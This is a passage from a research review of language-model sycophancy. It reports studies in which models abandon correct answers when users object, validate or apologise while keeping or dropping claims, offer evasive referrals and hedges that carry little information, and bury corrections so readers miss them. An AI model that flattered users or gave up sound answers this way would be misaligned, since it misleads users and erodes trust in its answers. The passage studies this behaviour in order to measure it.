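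The paper concludes that nearly all of the effect comes from the named answer. This is true of the mistakes the model corrected, but not of the right answers it abandoned. Naming the right answer corrected most of the mistakes whether or not the user also objected, while a bare objection, such as "I think that's wrong", corrected only 15% of them. A bare objection made the model abandon 60% of its right answers, almost as many as when the user simply stated a wrong one. The paper describes this as instability without direction, which seems fair.

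When the user named a wrong answer, the model gave up 30 right answers if the message included an objection and 77 if it didn't. The objection itself may have little to do with this apparent benefit, because the messages also differed in other wording.

Three more requests corrected only two of the 81 mistakes that remained after one request to answer again, and starting a fresh conversation corrected none. Naming the right answer at the third turn corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing. Four models also received sentences from reference documents. A sentence that contained the answer corrected 67–76% of persistent mistakes, and one that didn't contain it corrected 2–12%. Sentences without the answer also led the models to abandon between 22% and 70% of the right answers tested this way.

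Models differed in how selectively they accepted users' suggested answers. When the user objected and named an answer, Llama 3 (8 billion) switched from wrong to right 48 times and from right to wrong 56 times. Phi-4 switched to the right answer 50 times and to a wrong one only 8 times, so a model can evidently be open to correction without accepting whatever the user suggests.

Tests like these also exaggerate how much harm reversals would do in ordinary use, because the simulated user disputes every answer. In the experiment, bare objections cut Qwen's accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. Suppose instead that users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, as in the earlier example, and that the model reverses at the same rates. It would then lose about 14 right answers and correct about 7 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall only to 56%, though such objections ought to raise it.

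### Attachment to a first answer

A model's confidence can depend on whether it sees its own earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, which also found that models overreact to opposing advice. They asked Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview questions with two possible answers. Each model then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, and answered again.

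A language model has no access to its first answer unless that answer is in the prompt, so researchers can remove its memory of the answer, which is impossible with people. Kumaran and colleagues showed models their first answer in some trials and hid it in others. When the models could see the answer, they were more confident in it and changed their minds less often. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the same answer to another model, so the models weren't just treating the visible answer as one more piece of evidence.

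Models therefore seem to have two opposite biases. A model holds on to an answer too strongly when it can see that the answer is its own, and it loses too much confidence when contradicted. Which bias prevails could depend on the question and the wording, which might be why the same model can seem stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in another.

In an ordinary chat, the model's first answer stays visible, which should make the model somewhat less likely to abandon it. PARROT and the climate ratings lack this protection because the pressure comes before the model has answered. Consistent with this, Celebi and colleagues cite a SycEval finding that rebuttals produced more agreement when they came before the model's answer than after it. However, the advice in Kumaran's experiment came from a model, and a human user's disagreement might have a different effect.

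### Calibration turn by turn

A model that gives up a correct answer could still report low confidence in the new one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested whether confidence stays accurate as a conversation continues. They calculate the expected calibration error separately for each turn, because pooling the turns can cancel errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives 100 first answers and 100 second answers, all at 70% confidence, and gets 90 of the first and 50 of the second right. The error is 20 points at each turn but zero across all 200 answers.

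They measure confidence mainly by the answer's likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. For example, an answer with two tokens, at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, has a likelihood of 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) questions from three sets and then sent it a persuasive message. Its calibration error rose by about 20 points on trivia, 14 on science questions and 10 on questions from web searches. The model became more overconfident, and far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Of the conversations in which its confidence increased, an average of 23.7% went from a right answer to a wrong one.

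The 23.7% figure shows that a rise in likelihood after persuasion doesn't guarantee that the model has kept a right answer. It isn't the share of all conversations that ended in a confident mistake, and it doesn't show that giving in usually made the model more confident.

Calibration can also get worse without any rise in confidence. If a model's confidence stays at 70% while its accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, its calibration error grows by 20 points.

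The calibration error of the models' stated confidence also rose in eight of nine combinations of three models and three question sets, by 4.5 to 19.8 points. It fell slightly for Gemma 2 on the web-search questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model to correct the scores, and its corrections kept the error below 10 points at each turn.

### Four signals from one conversation

*Not One Belief* compares four measures of a model's confidence on the same conversations. The first is the likelihood the model assigns to its answer, and the second is the confidence it states as a number. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The fourth is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether its first answers were right, and then left unchanged.

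The study happens to share a model and a question set with Zhang and colleagues, so their calibration errors can be set side by side. These are the figures for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on trivia, in percentage points, before and after a message that tries to persuade the model of a wrong answer:

| Measure of confidence | Zhang and colleagues | *Not One Belief* |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the answer | 24.1 → 33.4 | 23.0 → 41.1 |
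| Stated number | 43.6 → 58.2 | 49.7 → 37.5 |
| P(True) | 31.4 → 38.3 | 22.0 → 20.3 |
| Probe | not tested | 11.8 → 26.0 |

Both studies find that likelihood becomes a worse guide after persuasion, but their results differ on whether stated confidence numbers and P(True) improve or worsen. The studies used different persuasive messages and samples of questions, and possibly different ways of asking for confidence. A claim that pushback damages calibration therefore has to specify both the confidence measure and the prompts.

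The fall in the third column for stated numbers isn't much of an improvement, because the model's stated confidence was far below its accuracy both before and after the pushback. Before, it stated an average confidence of 28% and was right 59% of the time. Afterwards, it stated 10% and was right 44% of the time. Its stated confidence fell after the pushback, while its likelihood hardly changed.

When the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.845. So the model adopted the user's answer but, when asked whether it was true, rated it as probably false. This looks more like going along with the user than being persuaded. But the result comes from one small model, and asking about truth may have prompted a check that the model hadn't made when it answered.

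When the user only asked the model to answer again, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that stayed wrong. It also rose when a wrong answer changed to the right one. On this model, the score seems to track whichever answer the model has settled on, not whether that answer is true. The pattern held on new questions for Qwen and, less strongly, for Llama 3, but not for the other four models. Phi-4 also differed in stated confidence, which rose after every kind of message.

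### Which kind of certainty changes

Most of the evidence that models become surer as they give in comes from their internal probabilities. In PARROT, GPT-4's confidence in the correct option fell by an average of 0.51 under pressure, and its confidence in the expert's wrong option rose by 0.69. For GPT-4.1, these figures changed by only 0.01 and 0.02. In the climate study, Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) got every rating wrong under the appeal to authority when it was given only the claim, yet its probabilities stayed tightly concentrated. Their spread was about the same as if it had put 90% on one rating and 10% on the next.

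However, high probability may partly reflect repetition. A word or option letter is easier to predict when the user has just written it, and *Not One Belief* argues that likelihood mostly measures this kind of fluency. A high probability for "Sydney" after the user has typed "Sydney" is therefore weak evidence that the model has become convinced.

The confidence levels that models state are closer to what a user sees, and the evidence on them is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that they usually became less accurate after persuasion. In *Not One Belief*, stated confidence fell for one model and rose for another. Even without pushback, it may not measure belief in the answer very well. *Not One Belief* cites a 2026 experiment by Kumaran in which stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later commit to its answer or withhold it than whether the answer was right.

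None of these studies measured how certain the second reply sounded, so their results can't show whether a model that switches its answer from Canberra to Sydney tends to write "You're right, it's Sydney" or "Perhaps it's Sydney".

Nearly all the detailed evidence on confidence also comes from small open models, because researchers can read their internal probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and *Not One Belief* mostly used models with 3 to 14 billion. PARROT covers larger commercial systems but gives no precise confidence figures for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the models that resisted best. Models that rarely give in may not become overconfident in the same way as the small models when they do give in.

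## Apologies, hedges and politeness as misleading signs

A model can sound as if it is giving way while its answer stays the same. When a user disputed that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one model replied: "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, argue that counting reversals misses much of what such a reply does. They describe each reply to a challenge on four layers:

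| Layer | What it records | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What happens to the original answer | Kept, softened, dropped, replaced |
| Authority | Whom the reply treats as the judge | The model, an outside expert or source, the user |
| Social handling | How the reply treats the disagreement | Validates the user, stays neutral, openly resists |
| Support | What backs up the reply | Nothing, reasoning, a general appeal to authority, a named source |

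The Berlin Wall reply keeps the claim, leaves the model as the judge, validates the user and offers no support. The researchers separately record whether a reply contains an explicit apology.

### Apologies without concessions

Alnasser and colleagues prepared 210 questions on seven subjects, split equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. Fourteen models answered each question once. The researchers then challenged that same answer with messages such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this", in mild, medium and strong versions. A Llama model labelled the 32,340 resulting replies.

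The models kept their claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. They validated the user in 85.1% of replies and openly resisted in only 2.3%. Validation is therefore almost useless as a sign of yielding. Even if every reply that dropped or replaced a claim validated the user, about 80% of the validating replies would have kept the claim or only softened it.

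An apology is only slightly more informative. About a third of the replies contained one, and 58.7% of those left the claim unchanged, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology. Apologies rose from 22.5% of replies after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones, even though both made the same criticism. Alnasser and colleagues found that revised claims did not rise with them, and concluded that apologies mainly repair the social relationship.

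Models varied widely around these averages. When Grok 4.1, Mistral (7 billion parameters) or the larger Qwen 2.5 apologised, they kept their claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models more often apologised while conceding. A reader who learned what an apology means from one assistant could easily misread another. The rate of dropped claims ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

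On questions of fact, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so keeping the claim was usually right. Apologizing for a correct answer isn't submissive if the model keeps the answer, but it can make the user think the model has corrected a mistake. The explanations and advice had no single right answer, so it's impossible to tell from the labels whether softening a claim was a warranted update.

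The labels are only moderately reliable. Two people who labelled the same 100 replies agreed on 77.5% of the labels across the four layers. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58. It was 0.91 for apologies but 0.54 for the claim layer, where they often disagreed about whether a model had kept its claim or softened it. Merging "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced" raised the claim layer's kappa to 0.67. The safer result is therefore that models kept or softened their claim in 83.4% of replies and dropped or replaced it in 16.6%. The 58.7% figure for apologies depends on the finer distinction, so it is less reliable.

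Apologies don't reliably predict what a model does next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied model agents that could cooperate with a partner or defect. Some apologised and compensated their partner, then defected anyway. Apologies may still help keep users in a conversation. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest positive predictor of sustained engagement. If developers rewarded engagement, they might also reward apologies, whether or not the model had corrected anything. The link with engagement is only a correlation, however, and students who stay longer to correct a model will also receive more apologies.

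### When a referral is humble and when it is evasive

A model can also respond to a challenge by sending the user to someone else. Alnasser and colleagues found this in 5.7% of replies about facts and 3.0% of replies about explanations, but in 28.3% of replies about advice. The rate was 57.3% for health advice and 49.4% for legal advice. It was much lower for advice about politics (14.3%) and religion (14.6%), topics that can matter just as much but have no obvious professional to consult.

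Humility can require a model to send a user to a doctor, since a doctor can examine the user and the model can't. But a referral also gives the model an easy way to abandon sound advice without explaining why.

Two medical advice examples from Alnasser and colleagues show the difference. In one, the model apologised, wrote that as an AI language model it was not authorised to give medical advice, and told the user to consult a professional. In the other, it apologised and wrote that having migraines three or four times a week is a warning sign that needs professional evaluation. Both replies get the same labels for claim, authority and social handling, but only the second gives a reason, which concerns the user's condition. The first would fit any medical question, and the lack of authority it cites, if real, existed before the user objected.

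A simple check is to delete the referral and see whether a useful answer remains. By that standard, current models seldom evade ordinary medical questions that nobody has challenged. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 60 low-risk health questions to five models in 4,320 wordings, in English and Chinese. It scored deflection from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and every model averaged between 1.000 and 1.002. The contrast with the 57.3% referral rate suggests that challenges prompt many referrals, but the two studies also asked for different things. *MIRA* asked for general information, such as the age limits for a vaccine, while the 57.3% applies to advice.

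Another check is whether referrals become more common as the need for them grows. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 840 short statements about depression and anxiety, at four levels of severity. Referrals rose sharply between no symptom and a mild one, but the models differed greatly in how they responded to further increases in severity. All eight made referrals in response to "My energy levels have not changed much", which discloses no symptom. Frequent referrals evidently don't stop models from doing a professional's job themselves, since they suggested a diagnosis in an average of 23.5% of replies in a sample that a researcher labelled by hand.

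Referrals also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports that 41 models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to patients and caregivers, but only 66% of replies to clinicians who described the same cases. The difference is sensible because clinicians are already professionals, but the models had no obvious reason to be more confident about a case because a clinician described it. The referral rate is therefore a poor measure of a model's confidence in its answer.

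People also disagree about when a referral is welcome. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), one user felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, while mental health professionals generally supported referrals to human care. Whether a referral is humble is a separate question. It is humble if the reply identifies something the model can't do but the recommended person can, and still gives whatever help the model can. A referral that replaces an answer the model had good reason to stand by is evasive.

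### Tactful criticism can score as sycophancy

Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake politeness for deference. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* raises this problem for tests of social sycophancy, which look for signs such as validation, indirect advice, a positive tone and acceptance of the user's framing. Many of these are also signs of what social psychologists call conversational receptiveness. A receptive speaker acknowledges the other person's perspective, points out common ground, hedges claims and phrases things positively, but may still disagree completely.

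The objection is about construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the trait it is supposed to. If tact alone raises a sycophancy score, a high score doesn't show that a model has deferred to anyone, even if models that defer more also happen to be more tactful.

The researchers tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Among replies that said the poster was in the wrong, those with higher sycophancy scores also tended to be more receptive (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. Receptiveness rose by 1.50 standard deviations, and sycophancy scores also rose substantially, even though an automated check found the same verdict in 97.9% of cases.

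Part of that rise was almost guaranteed, because the instructions asked for replies that showed the writer had listened, and the scoring counts such acknowledgments as validation. This doesn't weaken the objection much, since the objection is that the scoring penalises acknowledgment. A better reason for caution is that the check treated a softer "you're in the wrong" as the same verdict, so some rewrites could have reduced the blame without counting as a change.

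In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites that reached the same verdict. The table gives the average advantage of the rewrites:

| Original written by | Quality (seven-point scale) | Poster more likely to listen (−2 to +2) | Would rather ask this person for advice (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.50 | +1.00 | +0.99 |
| Models | +0.13 | +0.24 | +0.20 |

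Sympathy for the poster doesn't explain the preference, because participants who thought the poster was in the wrong still rated the rewritten human comments 1.66 points higher than the originals. For model replies, their preference on quality was too small to distinguish from zero (0.12, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.28).

The two rows probably differ because many of the human comments were blunt or insulting, while the models' originals were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive on average. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer tact to rudeness, but much weaker evidence that an already polite model should become more receptive. The researchers also asked participants to predict whether the poster would listen, but did not test whether any poster did.

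Receptiveness and deference can rise together. When Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were simply told to be more receptive, their verdicts shifted toward the user. On a scale where 0.5 means that telling the story from the user's side makes no difference, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. A method that settles the model's verdict before changing its tone largely avoided this shift.

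### Corrections that readers miss

Tact is a problem if the reader doesn't notice the disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with false statements from a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Seven models received the statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, usually inside a request for something else. For example, a student might ask for search terms about a false claim in a textbook, or a professor might ask for papers on such a claim.

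The researchers then labeled individual phrases instead of whole replies, as explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise or confirmation. The models pushed back in 65.3% of the replies to these requests, and 29.4% of all replies combined pushback with praise or confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined them in 60.1% of its replies. The praise or confirmation usually came first. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most replies that pushed back did so only indirectly.

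Ignorance doesn't fully explain the softness, because models generally pushed back more when a user directly asked whether the same statement was true. They also pushed back less against claims from a textbook than against claims from a friend. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since textbooks are usually more reliable, but a model that can recognise a statement as false has little reason to treat the textbook as correct.

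To see how readers respond, the researchers recruited 300 people, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each participant saw one of four kinds of reply:

- affirmation only
- affirmation followed by indirect pushback
- indirect pushback only
- explicit refutation without affirmation

All participants rated the accuracy of five false statements, read a model's reply to each, and rated the statements again. They believed they were judging the quality of suggested search terms, which kept their attention roughly where a student's would be.

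Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Even that had a limited effect, as the share of ratings that called the false statement inaccurate after the reply shows:

| Language | Indirect pushback only | Explicit refutation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German | 28.6% | 43.8% |

In more than half of the ratings, raters still failed to identify the statement as false after an explicit refutation. The replies were long and technical. Replies to such requests averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any pushback.

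Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed ratings. Culture might explain the difference, but the Chinese participants also had more formal education on average, and the five statements were different in each language. Each condition had only about 25 people per language.

The advantage of explicit refutation may come partly from the amount of pushback. Explicit replies had to contain several refuting phrases and could also include indirect pushback, while replies with only indirect pushback had at most two lines of it. A reply with a single "this is false" might therefore have had less effect.

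The two experiments on readers are compatible. The receptive rewrites on Reddit still told the poster that they were in the wrong, whereas the indirect replies in *Pushback in a Haystack* never plainly called the statement false. The researchers considered testing replies that combined explicit refutation with affirmation, but the models had written too few. Such a reply to someone who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital could read, "I can see why you'd think so, since it's the biggest city, but the capital is Canberra." It might well have the benefits of both tact and clarity, but neither experiment tested how this kind of reply affects beliefs about facts.

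### Hedges that report doubt and hedges that only soften

A hedge such as "I think" can report doubt or just make disagreement more pleasant. Ulmer and colleagues note that it can also protect a speaker's credibility if the claim turns out to be wrong. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) observes that computational research on hedging has not distinguished performed hesitancy from genuine signals of doubt. The wording can be identical, so telling them apart requires looking at when a model hedges.

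A hedge reports doubt to the extent that the model hedges more often when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a hedge multiplies the odds of error by a likelihood ratio, which here is the share of wrong answers that the model hedges divided by the share of right answers that it hedges. If the ratio is 1, hedges carry no information about error, however modest they sound. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 80 right, and hedge 25 times:

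| | Hedged right answers | Hedged wrong answers | Hedged answers that are wrong | Plain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 60% | 7% |
| Model B | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 20% | 20% |

Models A and B hedge equally often, but only Model A's hedges help the user decide which answers to check, because Model B's are just a matter of style.

Real models seem to fall between the two. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail missing. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers didn't ask for confidence, so any hedges were unprompted. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a ratio of 2.2, so a hedge roughly doubled the odds of error. Hedged answers were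 wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

These hedges are only a weak sign of error. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. A reader given one wrong answer and one right answer, each picked at random, could use the wording to identify the wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The hedges also understate the risk, because "I think" suggests mild doubt when the answer is more likely wrong than right.

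When the questions left out a key detail and the models answered instead of asking what the user meant, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. But they hedged wrong answers to these incomplete questions (27.3%) about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (22.3%), and the difference could be chance. The models had an obvious reason for doubt, since they had to guess, for example, which chief the user meant, but most of their wrong answers didn't express any.

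Sadi and colleagues studied first answers, but hedges after pushback need more careful testing. Suppose a model hedges every answer that a user disputes. In the earlier example of 100 answers at 90% confidence, users dispute 24, of which 6 are wrong, and accept 76, of which 4 are wrong. The model's hedged answers would be wrong 25% of the time and its plain answers about 5%. The hedges would look informative, but all the information would come from which answers users chose to dispute. Some extra doubt after an objection is justified, but this model would hedge a disputed "Canberra" as much as a disputed guess about a small town's population in 1911.

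To tell informative hedges from polite ones, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers that users have disputed in the same words. If the model hedges more often on the wrong ones, its hedging reflects more than the fact that somebody objected. They could then keep the question and answer fixed and vary only the user's rank or tone. Extra hedging toward a monarch, as in the role-play by Ulmer and colleagues, is a sign of politeness. Informative hedging should depend strongly on whether the answer is right and hardly at all on the user's rank or tone, unless the user's rank is real evidence about who is right.

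## Whether doubt or deference causes the reversal

A model that gives up a correct answer may have been unsure of it from the start, or it may have been sure and deferred to the user anyway. Its second reply is a poor guide to which happened, because apologies and hedges often have little to do with doubt. Guo and colleagues instead measure a model's doubt before anyone questions its answer, using a test they call MUSE ("Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation").

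### How MUSE works

MUSE uses multiple-choice questions with ten options and has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question up to 100 times in separate conversations, and count how often it picks each option.
2. Convert the counts into a single measure of doubt, the entropy.
3. Ask the question again with four options, the right answer and three random wrong ones. Once the model has chosen, suggest a fifth option, which is always wrong, and ask the model to decide between its own answer and the new one.
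4. Plot how often the model switches against the entropy.

If $p(a)$ is the share of samples in which the model picked option $a$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

Suppose a model only ever answers Canberra or Sydney. If it answers Canberra every time, the entropy is 0. If it gives each answer half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If it answers Canberra 90 times in 100, the entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1$, or about 0.47 bits.

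Guo and colleagues call a switch at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to preference training. They call a switch at higher entropy "uncertainty-driven conformity". They liken the first to normative influence in people and the second to informational influence.

They tested seven models on about 3,200 questions. Six were open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. The seventh was GPT-5.4, which they sampled only 50 times per question, on 300 questions per task, to save money. The table gives the percentage of answers that the models abandoned for the suggested one:

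| Task | Seven-model average, samples all agreed | Seven-model average, samples varied | GPT-5.4, samples all agreed | GPT-5.4, samples varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |

In 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task, models switched more often when their samples had varied. The largest difference was for Llama 3.3 on economics, where the switch rate rose from 7.0% to 77.2%. Some of these rates are based on few questions. GPT-5.4's samples varied on only about 10% of the economics questions, so its 21.9% switch rate on those questions represents roughly seven switches.

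However, doubt explains a fairly small share of the reversals. If the models had switched on every question as rarely as they did on those they answered unanimously, the average switch rate would have fallen only from 31.3% to 29.0% on diagnosis and from 12.6% to 10.1% on economics. By this measure, doubt explains 7% to 20% of the reversals, depending on the task. Guo and colleagues are right that other tests overstate sycophancy by ignoring doubt, but by their own definitions the overstatement is modest.

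Two further experiments varied the suggestion. In one, the researchers suggested the wrong option that the model had picked most often. Models switched to it more often than to a random or rarely picked option, whether their sampled answers had agreed or varied.

The other experiment varied who made the suggestion. The main tests used the neutral wording "Consider this alternative option". Models generally switched more when the user endorsed the new option with "I believe the correct answer is", and more still when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. On economics questions, the experts' backing made Mistral and Qwen switch more even at zero entropy. It barely changed how often GPT-5.4 switched at zero entropy, but made its switching rate rise more steeply with entropy.

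### What unanimous answers can show

"Pure sycophancy" is a strange name for the switches in the main tests, because the message is worded neutrally and the user has expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. The model might still take the message as a hint that the new option is worth choosing, as a student might if an examiner asked the same thing.

Some switches may be the model returning to its original first choice rather than conceding. Because the researchers cut ten options to four, the model's first choice can be removed and then return as the suggestion. When the first choice is wrong, this happens by chance one time in nine, so it could account for up to 11 percentage points of a switch rate, and less when the model is mostly right. In the experiment with popular suggestions, a wrong first choice always returns as the suggestion, so the effect of plausibility is probably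 smaller than it appears.

MUSE also has no control condition in which the user says something irrelevant. Huang and Cai included one in their study of moral verdicts. After the user merely mentioned having looked at the question again that evening, OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), tested partway through its initial training, had a 46% probability of abandoning the verdict they had given it. Finished assistants are presumably steadier, but without such a control it's hard to say how many of the switches in MUSE the user's suggestion caused.

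Consistent answers don't prove certainty. A model with a 3% chance of giving a different answer on each try will still give 100 identical answers about 5% of the time. For GPT-5.4, which was sampled 50 times, a 6% chance gives about the same result. Such small doubt justifies few of the switches, since a model that is 94% or 97% sure shouldn't change its answer because of a weak hint.

A more serious problem is that a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Yao and colleagues found that later training can make models much surer without making them correspondingly more accurate. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers the same way every time. By the earlier Bayesian calculation, a bare objection could then justify withdrawing the answer, even though the entropy is zero.

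### Do confident reversals come from preference training?

Guo and colleagues didn't compare assistants with base models, which have had only the initial training on text, and they list this as a limitation. Without that comparison, we can't conclude that preference training causes the switches at zero entropy.

Yao and colleagues come close to making the missing comparison. They took questions that each model answered correctly and divided them into five equal groups by how firmly the model held its answer. When the user only objected, the base models gave up almost none of the answers in the firmest group, while the released models gave up between 6% and 52%. Later training therefore seems to make models reverse confident answers in response to bare objections.

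The results are less clear when the user names another answer, which is closer to what MUSE does. Among the firmest answers, the base version of Mistral never switched and the released version nearly always did. But the base version of Llama 3.1 already switched about half the time, and the released version of Qwen 2.5 switched about a quarter of the time, less often than its base version. A reversal at zero entropy can therefore come from later training in one model family and from initial training in another.

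Even when later training causes the reversals, preference training may not be the cause. Tülu 3 gave in to bare objections most readily after training on example responses, and preference training then made it less likely to do so. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in SmolLM3, which abandoned 24.5% of its correct answers just before training on example responses and more than twice that share afterward.

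The base models aren't a clean baseline, because developers often add instructions and answers to the last part of the initial training. In OLMo 3, yielding rose sharply at this stage. Huang and Cai found that before the model trained on the new data, an opposing opinion raised the chance of it abandoning a verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. After 2,000 steps on that data, the difference was 59 points. In another model, Apertus, the difference stayed low until the training on example responses. Models may therefore learn to yield partly from examples of how users and assistants usually talk, before anyone rates their replies.

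### Why doubt raises the reversal rate on either explanation

The upward slope in MUSE seems to show that doubt is a separate cause of reversals. But a single, constant pull toward the user's answer would produce the same slope. Yao and colleagues describe a reversal with two quantities, both in log-odds. The lead is how far the model prefers its own answer to the user's, and the push is how much of that lead the user's claim removes:

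$$\text{lead after}=\text{lead before}-\text{push}$$

The model switches if the push is larger than the lead. Suppose a user who believes the capital is Sydney always exerts a push of 2, and that Canberra and Sydney are the only candidates:

| Confidence in Canberra before | Lead before | Lead after | Confidence in Canberra after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | −0.61 | 35% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.94 | 72% |
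| 99% | 4.60 | 2.60 | 93% |

Only the least certain answer changes, although the user has exactly the same influence in each row.

Real models behave roughly this way when the user makes the claim in the same message as the question. The push from "I think the answer is B" varied at most two- or threefold between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead of the model's own answer grew several-fold. A model that reverses less often may therefore just have larger leads, which will also make its wrong answers harder to correct.

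Bayes' rule would also produce a constant push, because in log-odds it subtracts the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the lead, whatever the size of the lead. So the slope that Guo and colleagues found could come from a model that treats the user as a source of evidence or from one with a trained tendency to agree. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the push is as large as the user's reliability warrants.

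When the claim came after the model had already answered, certainty often did much less to prevent a switch. Yao and colleagues found that most of the released models they tested gave up answers they were certain of nearly as often as answers they were unsure of, a pattern they call compliance. Some of those models switched almost every time, which a very large constant push would also cause. Tülu 3 is a better example of compliance because its switching rate was well below 100% but still hardly fell as certainty rose.

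### Users as one source among many

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* starts with the user's pushback rather than the model's doubt. Shapira and colleagues argue that models revise their answers in response to all sorts of information in the prompt, which is generally useful, and that sycophancy about facts occurs when models give a user's claim too much weight in this process.

They tested four commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on difficult multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had judged most plausible, and varied who the sentence was attributed to.

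Claims from experts, textbooks and several agreeing sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own belief did. When a credible source and the user gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. An official result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive. But most models shifted nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer, even though anyone can type such a report.

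The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how readily a model should follow a source. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of ten options and spreads the rest of its confidence evenly over the others. If a source that is right 90% of the time names another option, and its mistakes are also spread evenly, the model should consider the two answers equally likely. On these assumptions, the model should switch to the source's answer only if the source's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. It can therefore be reasonable for a model to adopt a wrong answer from a very reliable source, but not to give up an answer it is sure of for one from a source that is right 20% of the time.

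In the experiment discussed earlier under preference training, the user's false claim swayed the models about as much when only an independent grader would see the answer as when the user would. The models could have ignored what the prompt said about the audience, so the researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer. They also added a small game in which one choice earned points only if the reply reached the user.

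In both conditions, the prompt told the model that its score depended only on being correct, which weakens the experiment as evidence against a calculated bid for approval. Even the condition with an audience discouraged pleasing the user, and this may have made the two conditions more alike than ordinary conversations and private grading would be.

### Opus 5 and Sonnet 5

If sycophancy is part of a general readiness to update, models that resist users should also resist better sources. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had initially got wrong, and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. These made up half of the set. The table gives the percentage of suggestions that two of the models adopted:

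| Model | User's suggestion | Credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 98 |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, even though half of them were right. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all suggestions from those sources, including the wrong ones. Sonnet 5's odds of adopting a suggestion were about 14 times as high when it came from a credible source as when it came from the user, compared with 1.4 times for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 yielded more to both users and credible sources, but it also distinguished more sharply between them.

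These averages don't show which model was more selective. Opus 5 could have averaged 27% by accepting 54% of the right suggestions and none of the wrong ones, or by accepting 27% of each.

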